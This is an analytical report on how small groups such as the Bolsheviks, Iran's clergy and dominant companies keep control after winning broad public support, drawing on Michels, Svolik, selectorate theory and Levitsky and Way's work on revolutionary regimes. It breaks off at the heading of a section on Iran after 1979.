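# How small groups keep control of a powerful technology or institution after winning broad support

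## What it means to keep control after a broad mandate

A small organised group sometimes gains control of a state, a technology or a company with wide public approval, then keeps control after that approval has lapsed or the public has lost any practical way to withdraw it. Political scientists have studied this pattern mainly in dictatorships and parties, with the Bolsheviks in Russia and the clergy around Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran as well-known examples. It also occurs in companies and government agencies. The Bell company ran most American telephones until 1984, the United States Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974, and Mark Zuckerberg still controls Facebook. Similar questions now arise about the AI developers OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff set up in 2021.

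In this report, a narrow group is a set of people small enough to coordinate directly, such as a party leadership, a board or a company's founders. Its mandate is the broad approval it first receives, through a vote, a law, donations, mass use or public trust, usually in return for promises. Control is the ability to decide what an institution does, or how people may use a technology, and to stop others from overruling those decisions. Durability means both how long control lasts and how serious a challenge it survives.

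How a group gains control, how it keeps it and whether the public still approves are separate questions, and people often answer one with evidence about another. An election victory shows how a party took office but reveals little about why it is still there twenty years later. Long tenure is equally poor evidence of consent, because a customer who pays the telephone bill every month may like the company or may have no alternative. In Democracy Paradox's *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes*, a discussion with two political scientists who study long-lived dictatorships, Levitsky said that public support helps a regime, but that a united leadership with strong security forces and no organised opposition can survive unpopular policies for a long time.

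### Who wins when a regime falls

*A regime-change power-vacuum conjecture about group belief* is an online essay mainly about how beliefs about AI spread after a shock. It conjectures that when a regime falls, the faction best prepared to seize power by force will normally take over, whether or not it is sane, decent or popular. The main example is Iran in 1979, where a broad coalition brought down the Shah and the clergy then pushed aside their left-wing and nationalist allies. Other possible examples are Russia in 1917, Weimar Germany and Yugoslavia. The author admits to not knowing the history and to probably oversimplifying the Iranian case, so offers the idea only as a conjecture.

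History gives mixed support to the claim that the best-prepared group wins after a state collapses. It is much easier to call the winner "best prepared" afterwards than to identify it beforehand. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) notes that the Bolsheviks had almost no presence outside the major cities in October 1917, and that Iran's revolutionaries had only an ill-trained militia. Weimar Germany fits the claim badly because the German state never collapsed, and the Nazis came to power through existing institutions with help from state officials. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, in the weeks after a collapse, a modest lead in organisation can matter more than a large lead in popularity. Even that claim covers only the takeover, and the winning faction can soon lose power to another.

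### Why control tends to stay where it is

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, gave the classic account of how leaders keep control in *Political Parties* (1911). He had belonged to the German Social Democrats, a party committed to democracy, and found that a small circle of officials ran it. He explained how this could happen without bad intentions. Thousands of members cannot jointly negotiate, edit a newspaper or plan a strike, so they appoint people to do it. The officials learn the work, keep the accounts and set the agenda of the congresses, and members who attend few meetings come to depend on what the officials know. The officials also depend on their posts. A former metalworker who loses a party salary may have to go back to the factory, so he begins to guard the organisation and his place in it more carefully than its original aims. Michels concluded that organisation itself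 produces rule by the few, which he called the iron law of oligarchy.

The best-known counterexample to Michels's law is the American printers' union, the International Typographical Union, which Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two standing parties contested its elections, and incumbents regularly lost. The union's locals were older than the national body and had kept powers of their own. Printers earned good wages, so a defeated president could return to the trade without losing much. They also worked odd hours and spent their free time together in clubs that the union's officers did not run, which gave opponents somewhere to meet and practise leading. Lipset, Trow and Coleman thought such conditions were rare, though a single union cannot show how rare. But the case suggests that Michels's law is a tendency with identifiable causes.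 Leaders are easier to remove when losing office does not ruin them and when their opponents have an independent base.

Michels was concerned with ordinary members, whereas Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) focuses on a ruler's powerful allies. It separates the problem of controlling the public from the problem of sharing power with the people who helped the ruler into office and could help someone else replace him. No court will enforce a bargain between a dictator and his generals, so their only real sanction is to remove him. That threat weakens each time he quietly takes another ministry or regiment without provoking them. By Svolik's count, insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, while popular uprisings removed roughly a tenth. The two problems also make each other worse, since a ruler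 who relies on soldiers to repress the public has to arm people who can then demand concessions from him.

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow argue that such allies stay loyal because a supporter who helps a challenger cannot be sure of a place in the next coalition. In their terms, the selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. Members of the winning coalition are one kind of essential supporter, a person whose cooperation a narrow group cannot do without. A defector's odds of a place in the next coalition depend on the ratio of the winning coalition to the selectorate.

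Suppose a leader has a budget of 1,000,000 and needs 100 supporters. A challenger with the same budget could offer 10,000 each to 100 people. If the challenger can choose them from a selectorate of 10,000, a supporter who defects has a 1 per cent chance of a place, worth 100 on average. The leader can therefore keep all 100 supporters loyal for a little over 10,000 in total and keep almost 990,000. With a selectorate of only 200, a defector has a 50 per cent chance of a place, worth 5,000 on average, so loyalty costs the leader a little over 500,000. If the leader needs 5,000 supporters out of 10,000, the entire budget provides only 200 each, and roads or clean water that everybody uses become a cheaper way to please them. The example ignores what a challenger would pay for help with the takeover itself. It also treats supporters as interchangeable, which may be roughly true of soldiers but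 not of scarce engineers.

Customers and ordinary citizens have no place in a winning coalition of 100. Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, such people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit limits control only where a workable alternative exists. It can also help those in charge, because the people who care most about quality, and would complain most, tend to leave first. The managers of a monopoly may be content to lose their angriest customers to a small competitor, and a government may let its critics emigrate for the same reason.

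### Levitsky and Way's account of revolutionary regimes

Levitsky and Way have assembled the most detailed evidence on durability, though only for dictatorships. Their opening chapter in *Revolution and Dictatorship* covers regimes that emerge from social revolutions. They define a social revolution as a violent overthrow from below, with mass mobilisation and the collapse of the old state, after which the new rulers rapidly transform the state and the social order. This definition excludes coups, as well as protest movements that replace a president but leave the army and the property system intact.

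*A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* traces a causal sequence that begins when revolutionaries take over a collapsed state, often with a small army and a divided party. Most governments that weak would look for allies and reassure investors. Ideologically committed revolutionaries tend instead to confiscate property, attack churches or landowners, repudiate foreign debts or try to export the revolution. Powerful people at home and abroad fight back. Seventeen of the twenty revolutions on Levitsky and Way's list led to civil or external war.

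Some of the new governments lose that war and fall. Those that win emerge with what Levitsky and Way call three pillars. The leadership is cohesive, because under siege defection looks like treason. The armed forces are large and loyal, because the party built them from nothing and its own commanders run them. Organised rivals are gone, because the war gave the government the means and the excuse to destroy them. Cohesion protects against a split at the top, loyal armed forces against a military coup, and the absence of organised rivals against mass protest, all common ways for dictatorships to fall. Soldiers overthrew only two of the twenty regimes, those in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau.

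On this account, moderation makes a regime safer at first but more vulnerable later. Guinea-Bissau, Angola and Mozambique all gained independence from Portugal in the mid-1970s under revolutionary parties. In Guinea-Bissau, the moderates soon prevailed, made peace with Portugal and did not challenge major interests. Way told Democracy Paradox that observers in the 1970s considered it more stable than the other two because it faced no insurgency like those in Angola and Mozambique. Guinea-Bissau had a coup in 1980, and its regime fell in 1999. The regimes in Angola and Mozambique are still in power.

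Levitsky and Way report that, among 355 autocracies since 1900, revolutionary regimes lasted nearly three times as long on average as the others and broke down at barely a fifth of the annual rate. About 71 per cent of them survived for thirty years, against 19 per cent of the rest. These statistics build on an earlier article written with Jean Lachapelle and Adam Casey. Inkstick Media's *Revolutions and lasting change*, which summarises that article, puts the average at nearly 40 years for revolutionary regimes and 15 years for the others. After adjustment for wealth, growth, population and oil and gas, a revolutionary regime was 74 per cent less likely than other autocracies to fall in any given year.

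Kwame Nkrumah's Ghana is a contrasting case. His Convention People's Party won three elections before independence in 1957, a mandate that few revolutionaries could match. According to Martin Dimitrov's 2023 review of *Revolution and Dictatorship*, Nkrumah's accommodating policies provoked no counterrevolution, and he never acquired the three assets. He did jail opponents, and in 1964 he made Ghana a one-party state. But he never gained control of the army, the one body that could remove him. The army was inherited from the colonial state and had its own traditions, and its officers resisted when he tried to introduce political commissars and party cells. That resistance contributed to the coup that removed him in February 1966. Ghana is a single case that Levitsky and Way chose, so it illustrates their theory but doesn't test it.

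### Objections and replies

Dimitrov admires Levitsky and Way's book but doubts that revolution alone explains why these regimes lasted. Only six of the twenty regimes fully developed all three assets: the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba, Albania and Angola. Five of those were plainly communist, and many scholars would count the sixth as communist too. Levitsky and Way also excluded thirteen regimes as foreign-controlled, including the communist governments of Eastern Europe, most of which, in his judgement, had the same three assets without a revolution of their own. Perhaps communist rule explains much of the regimes' durability. Other regimes have lasted without fully developing all three assets, and Algeria's has lasted six decades with only one.

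The statistical appendix to *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) reports that revolutionary regimes had a yearly risk of breakdown 64 to 71 per cent lower than other autocracies, even after controlling for communism. Communism therefore does not explain away the link between revolution and durability. This result does not rule out Dimitrov's suggestion that communism explains the three assets. In the same regressions, communist regimes installed by a foreign power also tended to last, although that estimate is weak.

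Some earlier condition may also produce both the revolution and the durable regime. Levitsky and Way concede that they cannot rule this out in an observational study, but reply that the known causes of revolution, such as defeat in war and a weakened state, should shorten the life of the next government. That is a good answer for conditions of the state, but a weaker one for qualities of the movement. A party disciplined enough to win a revolution may have been disciplined enough to rule for decades even without the war.

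The number of cases is also very small, as Levitsky remarked in the Democracy Paradox interview. Lachapelle and colleagues tested how far the result depends on a few countries by removing the longest-lived revolutionary regimes one by one. Without Mexico, the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Algeria, the remaining regimes' yearly risk of breakdown was still 53 per cent lower than that of other autocracies. When they also adjusted for type of regime (party-based, military, personal or monarchical), the difference was no longer statistically significant after four removals. This test is severe because removing the longest survivors is bound to shrink an effect on survival, and because a strong ruling party is partly a product of the revolution, so adjusting for regime type removes part of the revolution's effect. Still, the size of the advantage depends heavily on a few countries.

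Evidence for the separate steps is less consistent than the headline figures. Revolutionary regimes suffered coup attempts at a rate about 43 per cent lower than others, which fits the theory well. To study army size, Lachapelle and colleagues compared individual countries with a weighted average of other countries that had resembled them before the revolution. Cuba's army grew far larger than its weighted comparison, while Iran's was on average slightly smaller. Measurement is also a problem, because Levitsky and Way call an elite cohesive if few of its members defect and an army loyal if it attempts no coups, and both tests come close to restating that the regime survived.

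### How much longer is "three times as long"?

An average hides how much regimes vary in how long they last, so it helps to estimate the share that survive a given number of years. The hazard rate is the chance that control ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If this rate is constant and regimes last *m* years on average, the share still standing after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*). After twenty years, that share is about 14 per cent if the average life is 10 years and about 51 per cent if it is 30.

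| Average life | Chance of ending in any one year | Still in control after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.5% | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 30 years | 3.3% | 72% | 51% | 26% |

If the average life triples, the chance of lasting a decade less than doubles, but the chance of lasting forty years rises about fourteenfold. Small differences in yearly risk therefore matter most over the long run, when the people who gave the mandate have retired or died.

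The same formula helps explain a mismatch in the survival figures. A constant yearly risk of about 1.1 per cent leaves 71 per cent of regimes in place after thirty years, and one of about 5.4 per cent leaves 19 per cent. The first risk is roughly a fifth of the second, as Levitsky and Way found. A fifth of the risk should mean five times the average life, but they report nearly three times. This is probably because nine of the twenty revolutionary regimes were still in power at the time of the count. Their final ages are unknown, so the average comes out too low.

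In practice, the hazard of losing power changes over time. Young governments fall more often than established ones, and old ones may weaken again. Levitsky and Way think that elite cohesion weakens first, as the founders die and the outside threat recedes, and that ambition and patronage then have to hold the elite together. Surveillance and party control of the army fade much more slowly. The willingness to fire on crowds tends to disappear with the founding generation. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders had an enormous security apparatus but had difficulty getting it to act against protesters.

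Studying only survivors would distort these findings. Radical policies preceded long rule in Russia and China, but also quick destruction in Finland in 1918, Hungary in 1919, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and Afghanistan under the first Taliban government. The standard data set of autocracies omits Finland's and Hungary's revolutionary governments because they did not last into a second calendar year. The dates on Levitsky and Way's own list give the 71 per cent figure only if those two are left out, and including them lowers it to about 64 per cent. When Lachapelle and colleagues reran their regressions with both included, the reduction in yearly risk was still about 65 per cent, compared with 74 per cent in the main result.

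The same problem is worse for companies and agencies, because nobody keeps a list of all the founders who won public trust and lost control within a year. The Bolsheviks, Bell and Facebook attract attention because they lasted. Their histories can show how a small group kept control, and in some cases what finally stopped it, but not how often groups with a similar start succeed. The survival rates of dictatorships do not apply to firms, which have no armies and operate under governments that can, at least in principle, break them up.

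### Four questions for every case

Comparing a revolutionary party with a telephone company requires questions that apply to both. One is who gave the mandate, in what form, and whether they had a way to take it back. Nkrumah's voters had a way in 1956 but had lost it by 1964.

The next consideration is rivals, meaning any organised body that could replace the group or force it to change course. A party's rivals may include another party or the army, and a company's may include a competitor, a regulator or its own board. It matters whether the group destroyed, bought or absorbed its rivals, or never had any, because a rival that is only inactive can return.

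Capacity is the group's ability to carry out its decisions without outside help, using its own loyal staff, money, force, infrastructure or computing power. The less a group needs other people's cooperation, the fewer essential supporters it must keep satisfied, and the less Svolik's allies or Hirschman's departing customers can harm it.

Finally, the group made promises in return for its mandate. Keeping them while rivals were still strong is weak evidence of good faith, since those rivals could have punished the group for breaking them. What the group did with its promises once nobody could punish it is more revealing.

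## The Bolsheviks in Russia, 1917–1922

The Bolsheviks, a Marxist party led by Vladimir Lenin, seized power in Petrograd, then Russia's capital, on 7 November 1917. The event is called the October Revolution because Russia's calendar then ran thirteen days behind the Western one. Tsar Nicholas II had abdicated in March, and a Provisional Government had since shared authority uneasily with the soviets, councils of deputies whom workers, soldiers and peasants elected and could in theory recall at any time. The Provisional Government stayed in the First World War and put off land reform until a Constituent Assembly could write a constitution. The Bolsheviks campaigned for peace, land and bread without delay, and for giving all power to the soviets.

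### How broad the mandate was

In the autumn of 1917 the Bolsheviks won majorities in the soviets of Petrograd and Moscow. According to *A Bolshevik October* (The Age of World War), they also gained control of the Petrograd soviet's armed wing, which then occupied the government's key positions. A national congress of soviets, where they were the largest party, approved a government under Lenin to serve until the Constituent Assembly met. Lenin did not want to give up power to an assembly, but he let the voting begin on 25 November. Siegelbaum, in *Constituent Assembly*, thinks this gave the Bolsheviks time, because many of their opponents took them for another temporary cabinet.

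The Bolsheviks came a distant second in the elections to the Constituent Assembly. The Presidential Library's *Elections to the Constituent Assembly began* gives them between 22.5 and 25 per cent of some 44 million votes. The Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs), a socialist party based among the peasants, won between 39.5 and 45.5 per cent. The counts differ because the returns from some districts are missing or incomplete, and because historians disagree about how to treat regional parties. One tabulation lists the Ukrainian SRs separately with almost 13 per cent, which leaves the main party with just under 38. Adding the regional allies raises the SR share to as much as 58 per cent, but the Bolshevik share hardly changes with the method used.

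Bolshevik votes were concentrated where they were most useful. The party won 45 per cent of the vote in Petrograd, against 16 per cent for the SRs, and Siegelbaum says it won roughly half of the soldiers' vote. Lenin (1919), using returns for 54 of 79 constituencies, argued that leading in the capitals and the nearby armies had mattered more than trailing in the villages. He was right in the short run, because peasants scattered across thousands of villages could not protect an assembly in Petrograd from the troops stationed there.

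Lenin also disputed what the vote meant, because the SRs had drawn up their candidate lists before the party split around the time of the election. Its left wing, the Left SRs, supported the October seizure and joined the government in December, but most peasants had been unable to choose between the two wings. Oliver Radkey, who wrote a standard study of the election, accepted that it did not measure the Left SRs' strength. Lenin's complaint was fair, but it was also a reason to hold a new election, as the German revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg wrote in 1918, and the Bolsheviks never held one.

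### Removing rivals, 1917–1921

Two days after the Bolsheviks seized power, Lenin's government issued a decree that let it close newspapers calling for resistance to its rule. Lenin presented the decree as temporary, until public life returned to normal. Critical papers survived in Petrograd into the spring of 1918, but hardly any outlasted that summer. In December 1917 the government also outlawed the Kadets, the main liberal party.

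On 20 December 1917 the Bolshevik government founded the Cheka, a political police force under Felix Dzerzhinsky. Cheka officers were supposed to investigate counter-revolution and sabotage and pass their cases to revolutionary tribunals, but from February 1918 they could shoot suspects without trial. Rabinowitch's *Coping with Crises in Civil War Petrograd* describes how the Cheka and its allies worked in 1919, as White (anti-Bolshevik) forces approached the city. Dzerzhinsky's deputy, Jacob Peters, sent thousands of armed workers on surprise night searches of "bourgeois" apartments. The authorities rounded up prominent citizens as hostages and interned the families of deserters. Dzerzhinsky asked permission to shoot those families. The party's Central Committee refused, but by then no body outside the party could have restrained him.

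The Constituent Assembly met on 18 January 1918. By the Presidential Library's figures, 410 deputies attended, including 155 Bolsheviks and Left SRs. The majority refused to endorse the soviet congresses' decrees. Guards ended the sitting at about five in the morning, and Red Guards, the Bolsheviks' workers' militia, stopped the deputies from meeting again. Few people fought for the Assembly at the time. Siegelbaum notes that the decrees on peace and land had already made it less important to many workers and soldiers. Some SR deputies later set up a government in the Assembly's name on the Volga, but it attracted little support, and the White admiral Alexander Kolchak overthrew it in November 1918.

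Lenin had justified the closure by calling the soviets a higher form of democracy than any parliament. Within three months his party was losing soviet elections too. *From the Power of the Soviets to the Power of the Party* (Shubin, 2019) describes what followed in several towns. In Yaroslavl, voters elected 47 Mensheviks (members of the rival Marxist party), 13 SRs and 36 Bolsheviks, and on 9 April Red Guards broke up the new soviet's first meeting. In Sormovo, an industrial suburb of Nizhny Novgorod, the Bolsheviks lost their majority, walked out and declared that power belonged to the deputies who accepted Soviet rule. They said the majority could occupy itself with trade-union, economic and cultural matters. In Kostroma, the Bolsheviks and Left SRs decided that the soviet could work without its newly elected majority.

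Historians disagree about how widespread these defeats were. Rosenberg (1985), in *Russian Labor and Bolshevik Power after October*, reports Vladimir Brovkin's finding that the Mensheviks and SRs won popular majorities in every provincial capital that held elections that spring. Shubin names a dozen or so places that the Bolsheviks lost, but considers them individual cases, some of them important, rather than the general picture. The two claims are compatible because many soviets held no new elections and Brovkin counted only provincial capitals. But the Bolsheviks lost ground in smaller places too. In a sample of 105 county soviets that Shubin cites, their share fell from 66 per cent in March to about 45 per cent between April and August.

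On 14 June 1918 the soviets' central executive expelled the SRs and Mensheviks from all soviets, although the Left SRs voted against it. Some Bolsheviks objected, including Pyotr Smidovich, a leading Moscow communist, who asked what was distinctive about soviet power if workers could no longer freely re-elect their deputies. Petrograd held its last contested election a few days later. Working factories chose 262 deputies, of whom 127 were Bolsheviks, more than any other party but just short of half. The party was still sure of a majority overall because it had reserved other seats for trade unions, district soviets and the committees of factories that had closed. Shubin writes that from July the opposition could operate in the city's factories only illegally.

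The Left SRs were the last party to share power with the Bolsheviks. They had left the government in March 1918 over the peace with Germany but kept their seats in the soviets, where they gained ground once the state began seizing grain. At the national congress of soviets in July, they and their sympathisers had about 31 per cent of the voting delegates, and the Bolsheviks had about 65 per cent. The Left SRs challenged 399 Bolshevik mandates, though Shubin calculates that they would have been a minority even under fair rules. On 6 July, two Left SRs who worked for the Cheka murdered the German ambassador, hoping to restart the war. Bolshevik troops defeated the party's fighters in Moscow the next day. The Bolsheviks then decided for themselves whom to admit to the congress, and by the end of the year local leaders were in effect appointing soviets too.

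Disagreement remained within the Bolshevik party, which had renamed itself Communist in March 1918. By 1920 the Workers' Opposition wanted trade unions to manage industry, while another group objected to the appointment of officials from above. In March 1921 the Tenth Party Congress ordered such groups to dissolve and forbade members to organise around separate platforms. A secret clause let the leadership expel even Central Committee members who disobeyed. Members could still speak as individuals, but they could no longer legally gather support before a vote, which made it much harder for insiders to replace a leader. Joseph Stalin became general secretary a year later and later used the ban against his rivals.

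### Building an army, a food supply and a party machine

The Bolsheviks nearly lost the country in the summer of 1918. A legion of Czechoslovak soldiers, on its way home through Siberia, revolted in May, and Socialist Revolutionary and White governments took over much of the east. In *Year One*, Serge compared the territory still in Bolshevik hands to the fifteenth-century Grand Duchy of Moscow. As late as March 1919, according to Rabinowitch, Lenin was willing to accept a truce that would have left the Urals, Siberia and the Caucasus outside his control, at least for a time. The Western allies ignored the draft truce.

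At first the Bolsheviks barely had an army. 1914-1918-Online reports that their call for volunteers in early 1918 produced 20,000 men instead of the 300,000 they had hoped for, and that the Germans defeated them at Narva. Leon Trotsky, the new war commissar, then stopped soldiers from electing their officers, and the government introduced conscription. By late 1920 the Red Army had around five million men on its rolls, although far fewer were at the front.

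An army of that size needed trained commanders, and nearly all of them had served the tsar. Trotsky recruited them anyway, through appeals, conscription and sometimes threats against their families. In a March 1918 speech quoted by Weapons and Warfare, he said that each leading military body had one military specialist and two political commissars. The specialist directed operations, and the commissars watched him for the party. This let the Bolsheviks use people whose loyalty they doubted, whereas Iran's clergy later built the Revolutionary Guards as a separate force beside the old army.

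The arrangement sometimes failed. In June 1919 the commandant of Krasnaya Gorka, a fort guarding the sea approach to Petrograd, went over to the Whites and shelled the naval base at Kronstadt. He expected officers there to rise as well and thought the advancing White troops were near enough to support him, but he was wrong about both. The Red Army retook the fort within days and executed 58 men from two smaller forts that had joined him. Rabinowitch's account suggests that many officers were disloyal but found it very hard to act together.

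Food was the other urgent need. In the spring of 1918 local soviets were seizing one another's supplies. Shubin describes how Tver took twenty railway wagons meant for Rzhev, a town in its own province, prompting a member of Rzhev's executive to propose seceding. On 13 May the government gave its food commissar dictatorial powers, and two weeks later it put the soviets' local food departments under him. Armed detachments and committees of poor peasants took grain from better-off households. The policy fed the army and, badly, the cities, without needing the consent of those who grew the food. It also provoked revolts and, as Shubin points out, gave peasants little reason to grow more than they ate.

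Control over appointments developed last. In early 1918 a post in a soviet still mattered more than one in the party. In March 1919 the Eighth Party Congress ruled that the party would decide all policy and important appointments in the soviets, trade unions, economy and army, through organised groups of party members who took instructions from above. This was hard to carry out with so few members. Grigory Zinoviev, the party's chief in Petrograd, told officials that he had 8,000 members in the city and needed 50,000, and many of his experienced people had already gone to the front.

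Military habits also spread into civilian government. *Red Army Mass Mobilization* describes the army as a model for the rest of the Soviet system. Trotsky compared the shift from workers' control of factories to one-man management with the army's shift from elected officers to appointed specialists. Workers and soldiers lost the right to choose who gave them orders, and their managers and officers now owed their posts to the centre.

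### What became of the promises

| Promise | What people received at first | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | Armistice with Germany in December 1917 and a treaty in March 1918 | Civil war, in most regions until late 1920 |
| Land | A decree of 8 November 1917 transferring landowners' estates to the peasants | Grain seizures from 1918; forced collective farming from 1929 |
| Bread | Shrinking rations | Famine in 1921–22, then a recovery |
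| Power to the soviets | Wide local autonomy for a few months | Expulsion of rival parties in June 1918; party control of policy from March 1919 |

The Bolsheviks kept their promises on land and peace within months, when they most needed support. This took little administrative strength, since peasants were already occupying estates and soldiers were going home. To get peace, however, Russia gave up Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic lands in the treaty of Brest-Litovsk, and the Left SRs resigned from the government in protest.

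Perhaps no government could have kept the Bolsheviks' promise of bread in 1918, with the railways failing and Ukraine's grain out of reach. Requisitioning then made the shortage worse, and several million people died in the famine that followed the drought of 1921.

The promise about the soviets was different, because keeping it would have allowed other people to remove the Bolsheviks. They began breaking it in spring 1918, as soon as they started losing elections. The land settlement lasted much longer, until Stalin's government forced the peasants into collective farms. By then no organised party or army could defend the peasants, so collectivisation is better evidence of how committed the Bolsheviks were to their promise of land than the 1917 decree is.

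### Kronstadt and the New Economic Policy

By early 1921 the Whites had lost, and the Bolsheviks could no longer tell workers and peasants that the alternative to Bolshevik rule was the landowners' return. A peasant army was fighting them in Tambov province, and strikes broke out in Petrograd. In early March the sailors of Kronstadt, who had been among the Bolsheviks' strongest supporters in 1917, rebelled. Their demands, which largely matched what the Bolsheviks had offered in 1917, were new soviet elections by secret ballot, free speech for workers, peasants and left-wing parties, the release of socialist prisoners and an end to the roadblocks where soldiers confiscated food.

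The government refused to negotiate with the Kronstadt rebels over the elections. A first attack across the frozen gulf failed on 8 March. A second, with a much larger force, took the base on 17 and 18 March, and several hundred delegates left the Tenth Party Congress to join the campaign. About 8,000 rebels escaped to Finland, and tribunals sentenced more than 2,000 of those who stayed to death. Anweiler (1974) ends *The Soviets*, his history of the councils, with this defeat because he regards it as the forced end of the soviet idea in Russia. The soviets survived as administrative offices of the state.

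During the fighting, the same party congress made a concession by replacing food requisitioning with a fixed tax in kind, and peasants could soon sell whatever they had left. This began the New Economic Policy, which also allowed private trade and small private businesses, while the state kept the banks, heavy industry and foreign trade. Lenin had sketched the tax in early February, before the sailors rebelled, under pressure from the peasant risings. But the Kronstadt revolt made it easier to get the tax through a congress that might otherwise have resisted a return to the market.

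Higher harvests and open markets removed the grievance peasants felt most without giving them a party, a newspaper or an army, whereas free elections to the soviets could have put the Bolsheviks out of office. The ban on factions, which the same congress passed, stopped party members who disliked the new policy from organising against it. By 1922 the Bolsheviks had survived the most serious challenge from their own former supporters, and they could still withdraw the concession, as Stalin did at the end of the decade.

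### Ideology, war or organisation?

Richard Pipes argued in *The Russian Revolution* (1990) that October was a coup by a small group and that one-party rule followed from Lenin's own ideas. The order of events gives him considerable support. The press decree, the Cheka, the closing of the Assembly and the dispersal of the Yaroslavl soviet all came before the Czechoslovak revolt turned scattered fighting into full-scale civil war. Brovkin's work on the 1918 elections also supports Pipes by suggesting that the Bolsheviks used force because they were losing votes.

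Rabinowitch doubts that the outcome was settled in advance. His books on Petrograd describe a party that was open, quarrelsome and responsive to its members in 1917, and that became authoritarian as it improvised responses to successive emergencies. Sheila Fitzpatrick also argues that the civil war gave the party its military manner and its readiness to coerce, but adds that the Bolsheviks had risked such a war and may even have wanted it. Levitsky and Way's theory that fighting for survival produces loyal forces and a united leadership fits this part of the history well. The mass army, the grain detachments and the central control of appointments all date from the war.

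A third explanation, that the Bolsheviks won because they were better organised than anyone else, is doubtful for the early months. Shubin gives an example from Kaluga, a province south-west of Moscow. In April 1918 the head of the provincial government, P. Vitolin, raided a monastery with a band of men, some of whom got drunk on the wine they found there. When the city's communists ordered his arrest, he formed his own provincial party committee, which cleared him by six votes to five. He kept running the province for some time because Moscow was too busy to intervene. Most of the party's discipline came later, and the party only needed more of it than its opponents had.

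Those opponents also had serious weaknesses. Rosenberg studied the Petrograd workers who called a general strike against the Bolsheviks for 2 July 1918, after guards had shot at hungry protesters in nearby Kolpino. Reports at the time claimed that 100,000 of the city's 146,000 workers supported the organisers. The government made arrests, broke up meetings and placed machine guns at railway junctions, and the strike failed. Rosenberg thinks economic collapse weakened the movement more than repression did. Employment had fallen by about half since the start of 1917 in the factories that sent delegates to the movement, compared with about a fifth in a sample of those that did not. Workers who had lost their jobs had little power to strike. The organisers called for civil liberties and the return of the Constituent Assembly, but had no convincing plan for food or jobs.

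The Bolsheviks' enemies also fought each other. *Russian Civil War* (Sumpf, 2014) lists monarchists, other revolutionary parties, foreign powers, national movements and the peasantry among those the Bolsheviks defeated. These opponents had no common programme, and many peasants who hated requisitioning feared the old landowners more.

The evidence fits a combination of these explanations better than any one of them. Lenin had made clear before the civil war that he would not accept an electoral defeat. If he had accepted one, the Bolsheviks would probably have had to share or lose power in 1918. But they also needed an army and a supply of food to stay in office, and they organized both largely in response to the war. Whether they would have tolerated other parties more during a less severe war is harder to say. They readmitted some Mensheviks to the soviets under close supervision in 1919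 and 1920, during the fighting, and suppressed the party after winning the war.

The Communist Party kept control until 1991. In *By Whose Authority?*, Anderson dates the collapse from November 1988, when Estonia declared its sovereignty. He also notes that Mikhail Gorbachev meant his reforms to strengthen the system, but they undermined the party. Gorbachev allowed contested elections in 1989 and gave up the party's constitutional monopoly on power in 1990. Leaders of the republics, above all Boris Yeltsin in Russia, could then claim a mandate from voters that the party leadership lacked. In August 1991 a group of senior officials tried to restore central control by force, but soldiers and security officers did not storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt failed within three days. Yeltsin banned the party in Russia that November, and the Soviet Union was dissolved in December.

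## The Islamic Republic of Iran since 1979

The Islamic Republic of Iran began with a far broader mandate than the Bolsheviks had. A revolution overthrew Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, Iran's last shah, in February 1979, and seven weeks later voters approved an Islamic republic almost unanimously. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the Shia cleric who had led the revolution from exile, then spent about four years removing the allies who had helped him win. By late 2026 the state he founded had survived an eight-year war with Iraq, repeated mass protests, and American and Israeli strikes that killed his successor.

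### The coalition and its referendum

Few of the groups that brought down the Shah wanted clerics to govern. The liberals of Mehdi Bazargan's Freedom Movement and the nationalists of the National Front wanted an elected parliament with real power. The left included the pro-Soviet Tudeh party and two guerrilla groups, the Marxist Fedai and the People's Mojahedin, which combined Islam with socialism. Merchants in the bazaars, angry at a price-control campaign that had fined or jailed thousands of shopkeepers, closed their shops and gave money to strikers. Oil workers walked out in October 1978, and within weeks production fell from more than five million barrels a day to under two million. The Shah's soldiers could not easily run the oilfields in their place. He left the country in January 1979, and the army declared itself neutral on 11 February.

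The clergy had a network with mosques in every town, which the Shah had not dared to close while his secret police were breaking up the political parties. That made the clergy the best-organised group when the state collapsed, as the power-vacuum conjecture would predict. But Khomeini was also the most popular man in the country, so the Iranian case cannot show whether organisation matters more than popularity.

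The new government held its referendum on 30 and 31 March. Parviz Osia complained beforehand in the newspaper Ayandegan that people could only say yes or no to replacing the old regime with an Islamic republic, whose constitution would come later (*A "Referendum" with One Choice*, 1979). Bazargan had wanted to call the new state a democratic Islamic republic, but Khomeini refused to add the word. The ballot did not include a question on whether a cleric should hold the highest power.

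VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports that officials claimed 98 per cent of eligible voters voted yes in the 1979 referendum. But the published totals, 20.1 million votes in favour and about 141,000 against, put the yes vote at 99.3 per cent of votes cast and nearer 92 per cent of the roughly 22 million people registered. Even a large error in these totals would leave an overwhelming majority. *1979 Iranian Islamic Republic referendum* lists the National Front, the Freedom Movement, Tudeh and the Mojahedin as supporting a yes vote, while the Fedai and the main Kurdish parties boycotted. Iranians clearly wanted to end the monarchy, but many who voted yes had a different republic in mind from the one they got.

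### Removing the partners, 1979–1988

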